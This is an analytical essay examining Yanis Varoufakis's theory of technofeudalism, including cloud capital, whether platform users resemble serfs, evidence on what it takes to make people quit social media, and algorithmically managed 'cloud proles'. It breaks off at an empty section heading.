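# Yanis Varoufakis on cloud serfs, cloud proles and the unpaid work that trains algorithms

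## What cloud capital is and how users are said to build it

Yanis Varoufakis is a Greek economist who served as his country's finance minister from January to July 2015, during the eurozone debt crisis. He argues that the big technology companies have built a new kind of capital that has replaced capitalism with a system he calls technofeudalism. *Technofeudalism* (2023) explains the theory to general readers in the form of a letter to his father. In *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism* (2026), he defended the theory against Marxist critics and revised parts of it.

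The theory has its own vocabulary. *Cloud capital* means networked machines and algorithms whose function is to modify people's behaviour, not to make goods for sale. *Cloudalists* own it. A *cloud fief* is a platform that looks like a market but whose owner's algorithm decides who meets whom and on what terms; Amazon.com is the standard example. *Cloud rent* is what sellers and others pay the owner for access to the people on the platform. Varoufakis puts it at up to 40 per cent of an item's price on Amazon, and in an interview, WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024), he adds Apple's 30 per cent cut of app sales. A *vassal capitalist* is a conventional business, say a maker of electric bicycles, that can reach its customers only through a cloud fief. A *cloud serf* is a user whose unpaid activity adds to cloud capital. (Paid workers under the command of algorithms have a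 separate name, cloud proles.)

Varoufakis denies that Amazon.com is a market, which he defines as a decentralised trading site where buyers and sellers meet freely. On Amazon, buyers and sellers meet only when the algorithm matches them, and each shopper sees a different selection of products. He compares the site to Gosplan, the Soviet planning ministry. The comparison is only partly right, because Gosplan worked with centrally directed prices, while independent sellers on Amazon generally set their own. His point about personalisation is stronger, because customers of an ordinary monopolist can at least compare what they see and organise a boycott.

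### Making goods and changing behaviour

Varoufakis defines cloud capital by contrasting it with ordinary capital, using Marx's definition of a commodity as something people produce in order to exchange it. Ordinary capital goods, such as ploughs, steam engines and industrial robots, help to make commodities, and in 2026 he called them "produced means of commodity production". He calls cloud capital a "produced means of behavioural modification". A Google search result is free to the searcher, so no exchange takes place and the result is not a commodity by Marx's definition. On this view, the machinery instead gives its owner power over the searcher's choices.

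Varoufakis distinguishes cloud capital from ordinary productive capital by how equipment is used, not by which company owns it or what kind of machine it is. When Amazon rents out server space, or Netflix or OpenAI sells a subscription, he counts the machinery as ordinary productive capital. The same server becomes cloud capital when it runs Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Nobody could therefore measure the stock of cloud capital just by inspecting the equipment in a data centre.

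Advertising is hard to square with the claim that cloud capital doesn't produce commodities. Google and Meta give searches and feeds away, but they sell advertisers access to the people who use them, and Varoufakis describes the rise of Big Tech as the commodification of targeted information. If an advertising slot is a commodity, then the machinery behind it produces commodities, much as a free-to-air television station does. Varoufakis answers that television only broadcasts, while cloud capital interacts with each user individually and in real time. That is a real difference in technique, and perhaps in power, but it doesn't settle whether the company is selling a commodity.

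### The Alexa example

His favourite illustration is Alexa, and the 2023 and 2026 versions follow much the same steps. People first train the device by asking it to play songs, order milk and turn off the lights, and each request leaves a record of their habits. The device prompts them for more, and returns music, videos and suggestions that they like. Once good suggestions have earned their trust, it selects what they see and hear to shape their tastes, and finally steers them to a particular product and offers to buy it for them on the spot. Amazon, which had no part in making the product, keeps a share of the price. Every response adds to the record, so Alexa ends up, as Varoufakis puts it, "training us to train it to train us". He contrasts it with Don Draper, the advertising man in the television series *Mad Men*. Draper could create a desire with a billboard, but he could not use it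 to collect passers-by's reactions, and he could not deliver the goods to their door.

The early steps are uncontroversial. The later ones need evidence, because a device can produce the same sale by predicting what people already want or by changing what they want. Varoufakis describes the change but offers no measurement of it. It is also unclear whether Alexa makes money. The critic Henry Snow called it "a multibillion-dollar write-off". Varoufakis replies that the loss is an accounting mirage, because Amazon sells the devices below cost and collects the rent elsewhere in its books, where accountants cannot attribute it to Alexa. He may be right, but if the rent cannot be traced to Alexa, no figure could count against his claim.

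### How a recommender system learns from clicks

A recommender system is software that picks which videos, products or posts a person sees next. In a simple version, the system keeps a list of numbers for each user and another for each item. The better the two lists line up, the higher the chance of a click that the system forecasts. Suppose it forecasts a 20 per cent chance that a user will open a cycling video. If she opens it, the forecast was 0.8 too low, and the program moves her numbers towards the video's in proportion to that error. If she scrolls past, the forecast was 0.2 too high, and the program moves them slightly apart. With *p* for her list, *q* for the video's, *ŷ* for the forecast and *y* for what she did (1 for a click, 0 for none), the adjustment is

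*p* ← *p* + *η*(*y* − *ŷ*)*q*,

where *η* is a small step size. The video's numbers move as well, so her click alters what strangers will see.

Commercial systems use large neural networks and many more signals, such as viewing time, pauses and purchases, but they repeat the same cycle of forecasting, showing, recording and adjusting. This works even if users post nothing. Because the system records reactions only to the items it has shown, its past selections affect the data it uses to make later ones. This feedback loop is central to Varoufakis's account, and that part of the account is sound.

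His account of the surrounding technology is looser. He describes three leaps, starting with algorithms that could "adapt their objectives". He compares them to a cook who switches to a vegetarian lasagne because the mince has gone off, but a recipe with a fallback instruction is ordinary programming. In machine learning, engineers normally fix the objective, and the numbers inside the model change. He then presents neural networks as exotic hardware. They are mathematical functions, usually run as software on chips, and what they have learned is stored in the strengths of their connections, not in nodes that each contain a piece of information. His last leap is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. He calls the part that helps the program alter itself the "reward function", but the reward function only scores results, and a separate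 learning rule makes the alterations. Many recommenders learn mostly from logs of past clicks without any reinforcement learning, so his 2026 remark that Big Tech built its cloud fiefs on reinforcement learning overstates its role.

Varoufakis's economic argument can still hold despite these problems. His emphasis on the opacity of algorithms is more damaging, because it suggests that nobody is responsible for how they steer users. Engineers often cannot explain why an algorithm made a particular recommendation, but the company still chooses its target, whether clicks, viewing time or sales, and can test the effect by showing different versions of a feed to two groups of users.

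### Three kinds of unpaid contribution

In Varoufakis's view, the great novelty is that users build much of the capital of a company like Meta without being paid. Henry Ford, he told Equal Times, had to order his machines from another capitalist, who paid wages to the people who made them. When New Left Review asked whether unpaid care work had always played this role, Varoufakis answered that carers help the capitalist economy run smoothly but do not directly produce capital.

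His "unpaid labour" takes in three different things. People supply content, such as videos, photos and reviews. They supply behaviour from which algorithms learn. And they raise their own cost of leaving, as followers, ratings and purchase histories pile up in one place. The book dwells on content and behaviour. The 2026 reply puts far more weight on the cost of leaving, and even equates Meta's cloud capital with its power to keep users engaged. In some ordinary cases the three come apart:

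| | Content | Behaviour to learn from | Own cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who uploads videos | Yes | Yes | Rises with each follower |
| Someone who scrolls and never posts | No | Yes | Rises a little as the feed fits better |
| A phone that reports traffic to Google Maps | No | Yes, speed and position | Hardly changes |
| A Wikipedia editor | Yes | Very little | Hardly changes |

People who upload content fit the theory best. People who only scroll make nothing for others to watch, though platforms use their pauses to tune other people's feeds. A driver whose phone reports a traffic jam is only driving. Varoufakis accepts such cases, and told WIRED that users add to capital "through our labor or our movement or our existence". If existing is enough, the word "labour" no longer refers to anything in particular that a person does, and the claim is only about who owns a by-product.

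The Wikipedia editor, who checks sources and rewrites paragraphs without pay, does the most recognisable work of the four. But she is not a cloud serf, because Wikipedia, as Varoufakis notes, is a commons that no owner "monetises". Outside companies can still use her text as training data, which raises a question about ownership. So a person becomes a cloud serf when somebody else owns what their activity produces, regardless of how much effort it takes.

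Of the three, users' dependence on a platform is the hardest to call work. Varoufakis has more than a million followers on X and says that he cannot leave without losing them. But he was making posts, and the dependence was a side effect. He also claims that Meta's cloud capital grows "in direct proportion" to its users' unwaged labour, which cannot be right. One more click adds almost nothing to a system that has already recorded a billion of the same kind, and someone without followers can post on Instagram every day for a year and still find it hardly any harder to leave.

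Varoufakis argues that posting is unpaid labour even when users enjoy it. He attributes the common objection that posting is simply leisure to the companies ("you love doing it"), and told Equal Times that willingness "doesn't change the fact that it's free labour". In the book he adds that medieval serfs would also have hated to lose their way of life, yet the landlord still took the largest share of the harvest. This is a good answer to the view that enjoyment rules out exploitation, but it doesn't show that posting is labour. Amateur footballers also play willingly and without pay, and nobody owes them wages. Varoufakis needs the further point that a company keeps something from the activity and gains by it.

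The review *Technofeudalism* (2025), in the Australian socialist newspaper Green Left, questions whether content is the source of the profit. Telephone companies and postal services could never have made money unless people had filled the calls and letters for free, and the reviewer doubts that the callers were providing labour. Facebook earns its revenue from advertising and uses content to attract an audience, as television stations and newspapers did before it.

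Unlike a phone call, which leaves no programme for other customers to enjoy, a video can draw viewers for years, and a click continues to affect forecasts. Television is a closer comparison than the telephone, but stations had to pay for their shows. Users therefore add to something durable that the platform owns, though it is harder to say how much.

### The wage-share figures

Varoufakis gives one statistic on this. He writes that workers at General Electric, ExxonMobil or General Motors collect about 80 per cent of their company's income, while Big Tech's workers collect less than 1 per cent of their firms' revenues. He attributes the gap to the work that billions of people do for free. He gives no source for either number, and simple arithmetic contradicts both.

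Meta's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $47.5 billion (Meta, 2026). *Meta*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information, counted more than 78,000 employees that September (Mann, 2026). One per cent of that revenue is $475 million, or about $6,100 per employee for the quarter and $24,400 for a year, which is too little to staff a software company. If average pay were $200,000, which is an assumption and not a reported figure, the annual pay bill would be $15.6 billion (78,000 × $200,000). That is about 8 per cent of annual revenue of roughly $190 billion (four times the quarter), and every further $100,000 of average pay would add about four percentage points.

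ExxonMobil's largest segment alone had revenue of $244.5 billion in 2025, according to a student report from the University of Iowa (2026). For wages to reach 80 per cent of that, or $196 billion, each employee would have to earn nearly $2 million a year, even if the company had 100,000 employees, a generous estimate. At the same assumed $200,000 per employee, the wage share is again 8 per cent, and including the other segments' revenue would lower it.

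These estimates are rough because they leave out contractors, treat one quarter as typical of the year, and depend on the assumed average pay, which share awards can raise sharply at a technology company. Median pay from company filings would make the calculation more exact but would still miss the few very large salaries that raise the mean. These problems are not large enough to make the figures of 1 per cent for Meta or 80 per cent for ExxonMobil correct.

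Part of the problem is that Varoufakis compares a share of income with a share of revenue. If a manufacturer sells goods for $100, spends $70 on materials and pays $24 in wages, then wages are 24 per cent of its revenue and 80 per cent of the $30 left after materials. A figure of 80 per cent could be true of some firms on the second measure, but then Big Tech's wage share must be calculated the same way.

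ExxonMobil also shows why a low wage share cannot measure unpaid work. No users create content for it, yet wages are a small part of its revenue because it spends heavily on crude oil and plant. Meta's low wage share has ordinary explanations too. Serving one more user costs it little, its strong market position supports its advertising prices, and it spends enormous sums on equipment. In its results for 2025, Meta (2026) expected capital expenditure of $115–135 billion in 2026. Waged workers build those data centres and the chips inside them, so it is hard to accept Varoufakis's claim to Equal Times that free labourers produce the vast majority of cloud capital. By August 2026 he had dropped the percentages but still claimed that Big Tech's wage bill is small because users do so much of the work.

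### Why users create no value on this account

Varoufakis argues that users help to build cloud capital but do not create the companies' wealth, and the 2026 reply explains why. In Marx, surplus value is the value workers create beyond the value of their wages, and the employer keeps it. Unproductive labour creates no surplus value, however useful or well paid it is. Cloud capital makes no commodities, so Varoufakis classes it as unproductive, along with any work that merely enlarges it, whether done by a rich influencer or someone who only scrolls. On this account, cloud rent must come out of surplus value that paid workers create elsewhere.

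Suppose an electric bicycle sells for $1,000 on Amazon and costs its maker $550 in wages, parts and wear on machinery. The remaining $450 is surplus. At the top rate Varoufakis quotes, Amazon takes $400 of it and the maker keeps $50. Users' reviews and clicks helped put Amazon between the maker and the buyer but added nothing to the $450 surplus.

Varoufakis explains unproductive work with a two-sector economy in which wage workers grow corn and mine gold. Corn feeds everybody and, as seed, is the only capital good. Gold is purely a consumer good. The miners' work is gruelling and gold sells for a high price, but according to Varoufakis, Marx considers the work unproductive because gold isn't used to produce anything else, or even more gold. Varoufakis acknowledges that influencers differ from the miners because their videos add to capital, but he concludes that this capital is unproductive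 and that their labour is therefore unproductive too.

The gold-mining example fits badly with the passage from Marx that he cites for it. Marx defines productive labour there as wage labour that replaces its own wage and "in addition produces surplus-value for the capitalist". Miners who work for a mine owner can do that whatever the gold is used for. A test based on whether a product re-enters production is closer to the economist Piero Sraffa's distinction between basic and non-basic goods. The choice of test makes no difference for ordinary users, who fail Marx's test because they receive no wage. It could matter a good deal for Meta's engineers. If advertising is a commodity and Meta profits from their labour in producing it, they would seem to be productive under the quoted definition.

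The idea partly predates 2026. In an appendix to his 2023 book, Varoufakis already says that the capitalist sector produces all of the economy's exchange value. But he also writes there of "universal exploitation" and counts cloud serfs among the exploited, which is difficult to maintain in Marx's sense if their work creates no surplus value for anyone to take. In the 2026 account, users strengthen the position of whoever charges the sellers and make it harder for themselves to go elsewhere, but the theory does not specify an amount they are owed for their posts.

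## Whether platform users resemble serfs

Serfdom differed between regions and centuries, but four features recur. The law tied a serf to a lord. In medieval England, for example, an unfree peasant, or villein, could not leave the manor without permission, and his children inherited his status. He owed dues, either in days of work on the lord's fields (*corvée*) or in produce. The lord's court had jurisdiction over much of his daily life. And he held land by custom, so he could normally expect to keep his fields as long as he met these obligations. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), adds that peasants had their own tools and livestock and the use of common land. Lords seldom interfered with the farming. They took the surplus openly, citing tradition or law, and used violence if they had to.

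A platform user has no such legal tie. Someone who deletes her Instagram account breaks no law, and nobody can fetch her back.

Jurisdiction is a closer match, because the company writes the rules, decides who has broken them and can shut an account. Morozov points out that non-Marxist historians tend to define feudalism by such arbitrary private power, under rules that people had no part in making and could not appeal. But a manorial court could fine a peasant over his ale, his fences or his daughter's marriage, and an English villein could not normally take a dispute with his lord to the king's judges. Meta can only remove people from its own products, and its users can sue it.

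A user's access to an account is less secure than a serf's access to land was. The company can withdraw the account under terms that it can also rewrite, and no custom protects the user. But a serf's fields fed his family, whereas most people who lost an Instagram account would be annoyed. Only those who earn a living through it would be in a comparable position.

### What the user hands over

The remaining point of comparison is the dues that serfs owed, on which Varoufakis rests his own argument. He likens the cloudalist, who takes what users produce, to the landlord who took most of the harvest. But a peasant no longer had the grain that the lord took, whereas a user who uploads a video still has it. The comparison has had a bigger problem since 2026, because Varoufakis now holds that users create no value, which leaves nothing equivalent to the harvest for the cloudalist to take.

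Other things users give up could count as feudal dues. A typical user spends more than two hours a day on social media, according to Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) in *Product market traps in social media*. This looks a little like labour service, except that people spend much of the time watching things they chose to watch. Shoppers may also pay higher prices if sellers pass on the cloud rent, but they pay as customers, and someone who never posts a review pays as much as the most prolific reviewer. The increasing difficulty of leaving, which Varoufakis likens to walls growing taller around users, would be a real loss, but it isn't a due in the medieval sense, since the lord's grain was useful to him whether or not the peasant could leave.

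The harvest comparison fits sellers better. A bicycle maker on Amazon owns its tools, decides how to produce and openly gives up a large share of the price. This is close to Morozov's description of the peasant, except that the peasant faced violence and the bicycle maker employs wage workers. Varoufakis calls such firms vassals, but a medieval vassal was typically a landholder who owed military service and lived off peasants himself.

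Morozov thinks the most important unpaid contribution to Google comes from publishers. Google indexes their pages without paying them, and he argues that its advertising would be less profitable if it had to pay for everything on the first page of results. He considers personal data secondary, though they make the advertisements more valuable, and he criticises as "user-ism" theories that explain the whole business through users' data. If he is right, many of the people whose work Google uses without payment are not acting as its users.

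### The objection from exit

Henry Snow made the most direct attack on the word "serf" in *We’re Still Living Under Capitalism, Not Techno-Feudalism* (2023), a review for the American socialist magazine Jacobin. He wrote that users "really can leave platforms and do so all the time". Varoufakis had described TikTok as a new fief for cloud serfs who wanted to migrate elsewhere, and Snow replied that serfs are precisely people who do not migrate freely.

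Good evidence shows that people move between platforms. In November 2025 an American court ruled for Meta in an antitrust case after finding that consumers switch between Meta's apps and TikTok or YouTube, as Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*. The government filed a notice of appeal in January 2026. Still, someone can spend an hour on TikTok instead of Instagram without closing their Instagram account.

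In his 2026 reply, Varoufakis accepts that users have the formal freedom to quit, but asks since when Marxists have been impressed by it. Marx's wage worker can refuse any particular employer but must work for somebody to eat. Varoufakis argues that a user can likewise delete any app, but that each of her own clicks, likes and reviews has made leaving harder.

I don't think this reply gets him to serfdom.

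In the passage of the *Grundrisse* that he cites, Marx contrasts corvée and slavery, where anyone could see the exploitation, with wage labour, where a contract conceals it. Morozov likewise says that peasants had no illusions about their freedom. So if voluntary choices conceal users' lack of freedom, users resemble wage workers under capitalism. Even if Varoufakis is right, against Snow, that users are not free, that does not show that they are serfs.

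He also observes that medieval lords poached peasants from one another by offering better terms, so rivalry over users need not be market competition. But the historian he cites for this, Michael Postan, found that lords' bidding for scarce workers after the Black Death undermined the laws that tied peasants to the land, which means that peasants who could move to a better offer were ceasing to be serfs.

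### What people would take to quit

Varoufakis does not measure how much users would lose by leaving a platform, but economists have tried to estimate it in dollars. They ask people how much money they would need to deactivate an account for a few weeks, and later make some of them a randomly chosen offer. Someone who asked for $50 is paid $60 to deactivate if the offer is $60, and gets no deal if it is $40. People therefore get no extra money by exaggerating, and may miss a deal they would have liked.

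Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues used this method with more than 1,000 American college students, asking about four weeks without TikTok or Instagram in different circumstances. A negative figure in the table means that students would pay to lose access.

| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user quits alone | $55 | $47 |
| Researchers also ask the other participants on campus to quit | $39 | $37 |
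| All participants on campus quit (users' answers) | −$24 | −$6 |
| All participants on campus quit (including non-users' answers) | −$43 | −$9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist. Habit can't easily explain the result, since a student has the same habits whether she quits alone or with others. Among users who wanted the platform shut down but kept using it, 40 per cent on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Only 5 per cent of respondents wanted a world without Maps, the comparison app, which has no social side.

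The averages make the trap look more general than it is. In the campus-wide case, 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the app, so most did not want to pay for a shutdown. For TikTok the figure was 60 per cent, but only 33 per cent of its users said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps a month's break on one campus appeals to people who would not want to abolish the app for good. College students are also unusually heavy users who see one another every day, so the pressure may be weaker elsewhere.

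The result supports Varoufakis's view that voluntary use can hide a lack of good alternatives. But it hardly tests his claim that by posting, users make it harder for themselves to leave, because followers and old posts can still be there after a four-week break. The experiment does detect the harm that users do to each other. Each student who joins makes it harder for the rest to stay away, and 83 per cent of the students who didn't use TikTok would have paid something to shut it down on campus. Lords held serfs by law and force, whereas most of the pressure on these students comes from classmates, although the company profits from it and can design the app to increase it.

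A much larger study, *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025), gives a different picture of what keeps people on a platform. It surveyed 19,923 American users of four platforms and found that they valued a month's access at between $78 (X) and $101 (Facebook) on average. Direct connections to other people accounted for only 8.1 to 23.7 per cent of that value. The rest could include entertainment, news and the advantages of a platform's size, so the result doesn't show that other people hardly matter. A high price for quitting doesn't prove bondage either, because people would want money to give up anything they enjoy. Aral and colleagues treat these sums as a benefit to consumers, but the student experiment is a reason for caution, since part of the $101 may be what people would pay to avoid being left out.

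Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues looked at where people might go if they all left a platform at once. In January 2025, days before a planned American ban on TikTok, they asked 900 of its users aged 18 to 27 how much they would value Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat if TikTok were banned nationwide, and if they alone gave it up. For all three apps, more people gave a higher value under the ban than gave a lower one, by 25 percentage points for Instagram and about 16 for the other two. In a separate exercise, more than 800 Chicago undergraduates agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day. For every ten minutes they cut, their use of other social apps rose by 8.6 minutes, though there was no control group. Users who leave together may therefore largely move to another cloud fief. This partly supports the idea that they depend on cloudalists as a class, as Marx's workers depend on employers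 as a class, but it counts against any strong tie to a particular lord.

Companies can also directly make leaving harder. *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of teenagers' privacy and safety settings, found that deleting an Instagram account took 13 clicks across 11 screens, which prominently displayed the less permanent option of deactivation along the way. TikTok's deletion process was short. Thirteen clicks are irritating and hardly amount to bondage, but users did nothing to create this obstacle.

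### Well-paid influencers

Some users make a lot of money, which complicates Varoufakis's description of users as serfs. He answers that Big Tech pays a small share of users because their work lures in the unpaid majority. He adds that sheriffs, vicars and court jesters often lived very well under feudalism. But sheriffs and vicars held offices that set them apart from serfs, so the comparison in effect puts successful influencers in a different class.

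Snow prefers to call influencers "stochastically waged laborers", who work for uncertain pay or the hope of it, and he notes that the most successful regularly move to other platforms for better terms. Calling them waged laborers also has problems, because YouTubers set their own hours, usually own their cameras, and receive a share of advertising revenue, which is more like a royalty than a wage. Many influencers look like small businesses that depend heavily on one distributor.

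The claim about recruitment is plausible for some platforms. When Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues surveyed another 601 people about a TikTok ban, the prospect of creators moving mattered most for YouTube, while the prospect of friends moving mattered most for Snapchat. The economist Richard Holden similarly argues in UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) that famous influencers can start a rush to a platform, but so can influential people on a university campus. Platforms don't generally pay popular students for attracting users. Another, simpler reason to pay creators is that their videos keep the existing audience watching advertisements.

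### Capitalism or technofeudalism

Whether users are serfs is part of a wider dispute about whether the system around them is still capitalism. Morozov thinks Google needs no new category, because the company produces search results and gives them away to sell advertisers access to the people searching, much as Spotify does with listeners who don't pay. He also asks why supposedly lazy rentiers spend so much on research and development. In 2020, Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $27.5 billion, up from $16.6 billion in 2017, and Amazon spent $42.7 billion.

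By 2026 Varoufakis did not dispute the point about investment. He describes the big technology companies as "capitalist enterprises driven as ruthlessly as Edison, Westinghouse and Ford once were". He still denies that search results are commodities, but Morozov's case doesn't depend on that, because the commodity Google sells is advertising.

Morozov returned to the subject in Le Monde diplomatique in August 2025, in an article aimed chiefly at the French economist Cédric Durand, who answered it in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025). Varoufakis responds to one of Morozov's arguments, that Amazon earns most of its money by renting computing services to other companies. He agrees that it does, but replies that tenants such as Uber, Airbnb and Meta use the servers to run their own cloud capital, which makes the arrangement a joint venture rather than a capitalist market. This contradicts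 his statement in the same essay that Amazon supplies an ordinary commodity when it rents out server space. The tenants are also clearly a mixed group, since he mentions that a failure of Amazon's servers in 2025 disrupted banking sites and the language-learning service Duolingo.

Historians object to the feudal terms. David Addison and Merle Eisenberg argue in *Capitalism Is Changing, but Not Into “Neofeudalism”* (2025) that the change is taking place within capitalism, and that feudal terms bring "more confusion than clarity". They add that different theorists draw on incompatible versions of the Middle Ages. The newsletter Modern Medieval endorses their article and also denies that feudalism ever existed as a system. This denial weakens the case for "technofeudalism" more than the case for "serf", because a historian can doubt that there was one feudal system and still accept that lords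 held unfree peasants.

In *Yanis Varoufakis’s ‘Technofeudalism’*, a review written in a penal colony, the Russian Marxist Boris Kagarlitsky (2026) agrees with almost all of Varoufakis's diagnosis and would have accepted the term as a metaphor. He objects to treating feudalism as an economy based on rent. He argues that under classical feudalism, lords took labour and produce directly, and the king, the lord and the village all had rights over the same land. Rent spread when bourgeois society was already displacing that order. Varoufakis's own definitions partly support this objection, because he derives cloud rent from absolute ground rent, the payment a landowner can demand for mere permission to use land. Marx developed that concept to explain farming under capitalism.

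*Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, in American Affairs, criticises Varoufakis's book for saying little about what feudalism was, and notes that supermarkets have held similar, if less complete, power over their suppliers for decades. French farmers were already protesting against this power in the 1960s. The historian Andrea Komlosy (2026), in *Rezension: Varoufakis' »Technofeudalismus«*, likewise finds the diagnosis strong but the name wrong, since behind the cloud are data centres and profits.

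Varoufakis now says that he never claimed a return to feudalism, though his earlier wording invited that reading. In the preface to the 2023 book, he describes profit giving way to "its feudal predecessor: rent", and in 2024 he told WIRED that "Profit drives capitalism, rent drove feudalism" and that the world had moved from one system to the other. In the 2026 essay, he describes a new system that is both capitalist and technofeudal, with capital more dominant than ever. Only aspects of feudalism have come back, he writes, much as the American constitution alludes to Athenian democracy without resembling it. He considers both names defensible and chooses the controversial one to jolt people's imagination, pointing out that Adam Smith announced a new kind of society in the 1770s, when its capitalist part was still relatively small. But Smith called it "commercial society", after what was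 new in it. "Cloudalism", which Snow prefers and Varoufakis lists as an alternative, would also name the system after what is new in it.

If the comparison is only an allusion, "cloud fief" works better than "cloud serf". A fief in this loose sense needs an owner who controls a space and charges for entry, and Amazon fits that well enough. "Serf" implies compulsion and dues, and ordinary users are subject to neither. They do contribute without pay to something another person owns, under rules they did not make, and many find it hard to leave unless others do too. The word also suggests the wrong remedy, which is release from a legal tie. The student who would pay $24 to be rid of TikTok is already free to leave, but she needs her friends to leave with her.

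## Cloud proles: paid workers managed by algorithms

In his 2023 book, Varoufakis defines *cloud proles* as "waged workers driven to their physical limits by cloud-based algorithms". His main examples are Amazon warehouse staff, whose electronic devices track them and set their pace, and people who work on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where customers post small tasks, such as describing a photograph, and pay a fixed amount for each. He also describes workers sacked by an algorithm for "inefficiency" who cannot reach a human who can explain why.

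Varoufakis calls the cloud serf's position essentially new, but he sees the cloud prole as an old kind of worker with new equipment. He thinks Amazon's warehouse workers would recognise themselves in Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times* (1936), in which a factory hand goes mad trying to keep up with a conveyor belt. He writes that Marx, in his chapter on piece wages, had already fully analysed everything that happens on Mechanical Turk.

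### The pace of warehouse work

Varoufakis writes in the book that Amazon workers must inspect and scan 1,800 packages an hour, or one every two seconds. He gives no source, but the number probably comes from a Guardian report on Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, which features Juan Espinoza, a worker he quotes. *Amazon Strikes Again Studet News Daily* (2022), a garbled repost of that report, also gives rates of 700 items an hour for a packer (about one every five seconds) and 400 for pickers, who fetch the goods (one every nine seconds). A person who only scans parcels as they pass on a belt might manage 1,800, but that is not a general rate for warehouse work.

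A New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald in 2021, gives better evidence of the strain. Even before the pandemic, Amazon lost about 3 per cent of its hourly staff each week, or roughly 150 per cent a year, almost double the rate in retail and logistics. People leave warehouse jobs for many reasons, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithms, but it does fit the comparison with early factories. Ford's turnover was about 370 per cent in 1913, just before it introduced its five-dollar day. Amazon's turnover also shows how far these workers are from serfdom, since it was high enough that some Amazon executives worried about running out of people to hire.

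The limits of the class are unclear. A friendly review in Foreign Policy In Focus objects that it seems to include only low-paid service workers, with no clear place for Big Tech's engineers and office staff. The phrase about physical limits would exclude them, but it would also exclude a call-centre worker whose software assigns and scores every call. It makes more sense to define a cloud prole as any paid worker for whom an algorithm sets the pace, tasks or pay. That definition includes the call-centre worker but excludes an engineer who largely plans her own day.

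### Pay that follows debt

In 2026 Varoufakis added a more serious charge, that software adjusts pay to each worker's private circumstances. In his account, Uber offers a reluctant driver higher rates until she starts accepting trips. Good pay and ratings encourage her to borrow for a better car, often from a lender connected with Uber. The algorithm then cuts her rates sharply, and because she is in debt, she works longer days instead of trying another app. Just before her monthly repayment is due, the rates drop again.

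He cites no study for this sequence, and some steps have much better support than others. The claim about promises and borrowing has a basis, since Uber paid $20 million in 2017 to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had exaggerated drivers' likely earnings and misdescribed the terms of its vehicle finance. There is also evidence of falling pay from Oxford researchers, who analysed British drivers' trip records in 2025. They found that average hourly earnings fell and Uber's share of fares rose after the company introduced dynamic pricing, under which fares and pay vary from trip to trip.

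Neither finding shows that Uber singles out drivers in debt. Average pay can fall because more drivers sign up, demand weakens or the company takes a larger cut from everyone. A driver who needs money at the end of the month may also accept worse trips, and so earn less per hour without any change in the algorithm. To establish that Uber does single out drivers in debt, researchers would have to compare what it offers drivers with different repayment dates for similar trips, and show that it knew the dates.

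Varoufakis makes the same charge against ShiftKey and ShiftMed, apps through which American nurses find single shifts. He writes that they track nurses' financial obligations and offer lower rates a few days before rent or credit card payments are due. He credits the writer Cory Doctorow with the description "Uber for Nurses", but cites no pay records or company documents. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, interviewed nurses for a 2024 report on such apps. Interviews are good evidence of how nurses experience the work, but nurses cannot see what data a company uses to set pay. The charge is still an allegation, though it may be true, since American companies can buy data on people's finances.

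Varoufakis's account of cloud proles fits Mechanical Turk worst. He now says that Amazon's software influences people's readiness to accept lower piece rates, in real time and according to their circumstances. But on Mechanical Turk, the customers who post the tasks set the price, and Amazon adds a commission.

He calls this adjustment an "important difference" from the piece wages that Marx described, which is hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement that Marx had already covered everything. Employers' use of debt isn't new either. Nineteenth-century mine owners who ran the company store knew which families owed them money, and the debt helped keep miners at work, but the owners couldn't recalculate each miner's pay every few minutes. If Varoufakis is right about the apps, the cloud prole's condition is partly new, but his claim about them lacks proof.

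### Software as the boss

The evidence on dismissal is stronger. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those workers later cleared their names (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Some workers could therefore get a decision reversed, so the book's picture of a worker with nobody to turn to is too bleak as a general rule. But by these figures, about one respondent in seven had lost access to an app over an accusation that did not hold up. Simet and Bacciarelli work for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns on the issue, but regulators have reached similar conclusions. In August 2026 the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

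The threat of dismissal also affects people who keep their accounts. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

In the book, Varoufakis predicted that algorithms would soon learn to break unions, perhaps by designing supply chains that avoid any warehouse where a union might succeed. A much simpler system had already punished strikers. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system was unlawful because it reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. The company had chosen to use a score that ignored the reason for an absence.

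Software now does some of managers' work well beyond delivery apps. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines algorithmic management as the use of software to fully or partly automate the assigning, monitoring and evaluating that managers used to do. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) describes a 2025 OECD study that surveyed over 6,000 middle managers in six countries, including Germany, Japan and the United States. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction. They also worried about unclear accountability, tools whose logic they could not easily follow, and poor protection of workers' health. The respondents were managers, so the benefits they reported may not extend to the people who work under them.

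Many of these employers are firms that sell ordinary goods. If a German factory uses software to plan shifts, the software is productive capital by Varoufakis's own distinction, because it helps to make commodities. A worker can therefore have an algorithm for a boss even when no cloudalist is involved. This supports his view that cloud proles are an old kind of worker, but it also makes their existence weak evidence of a new economic system.

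### Drivers and data labellers

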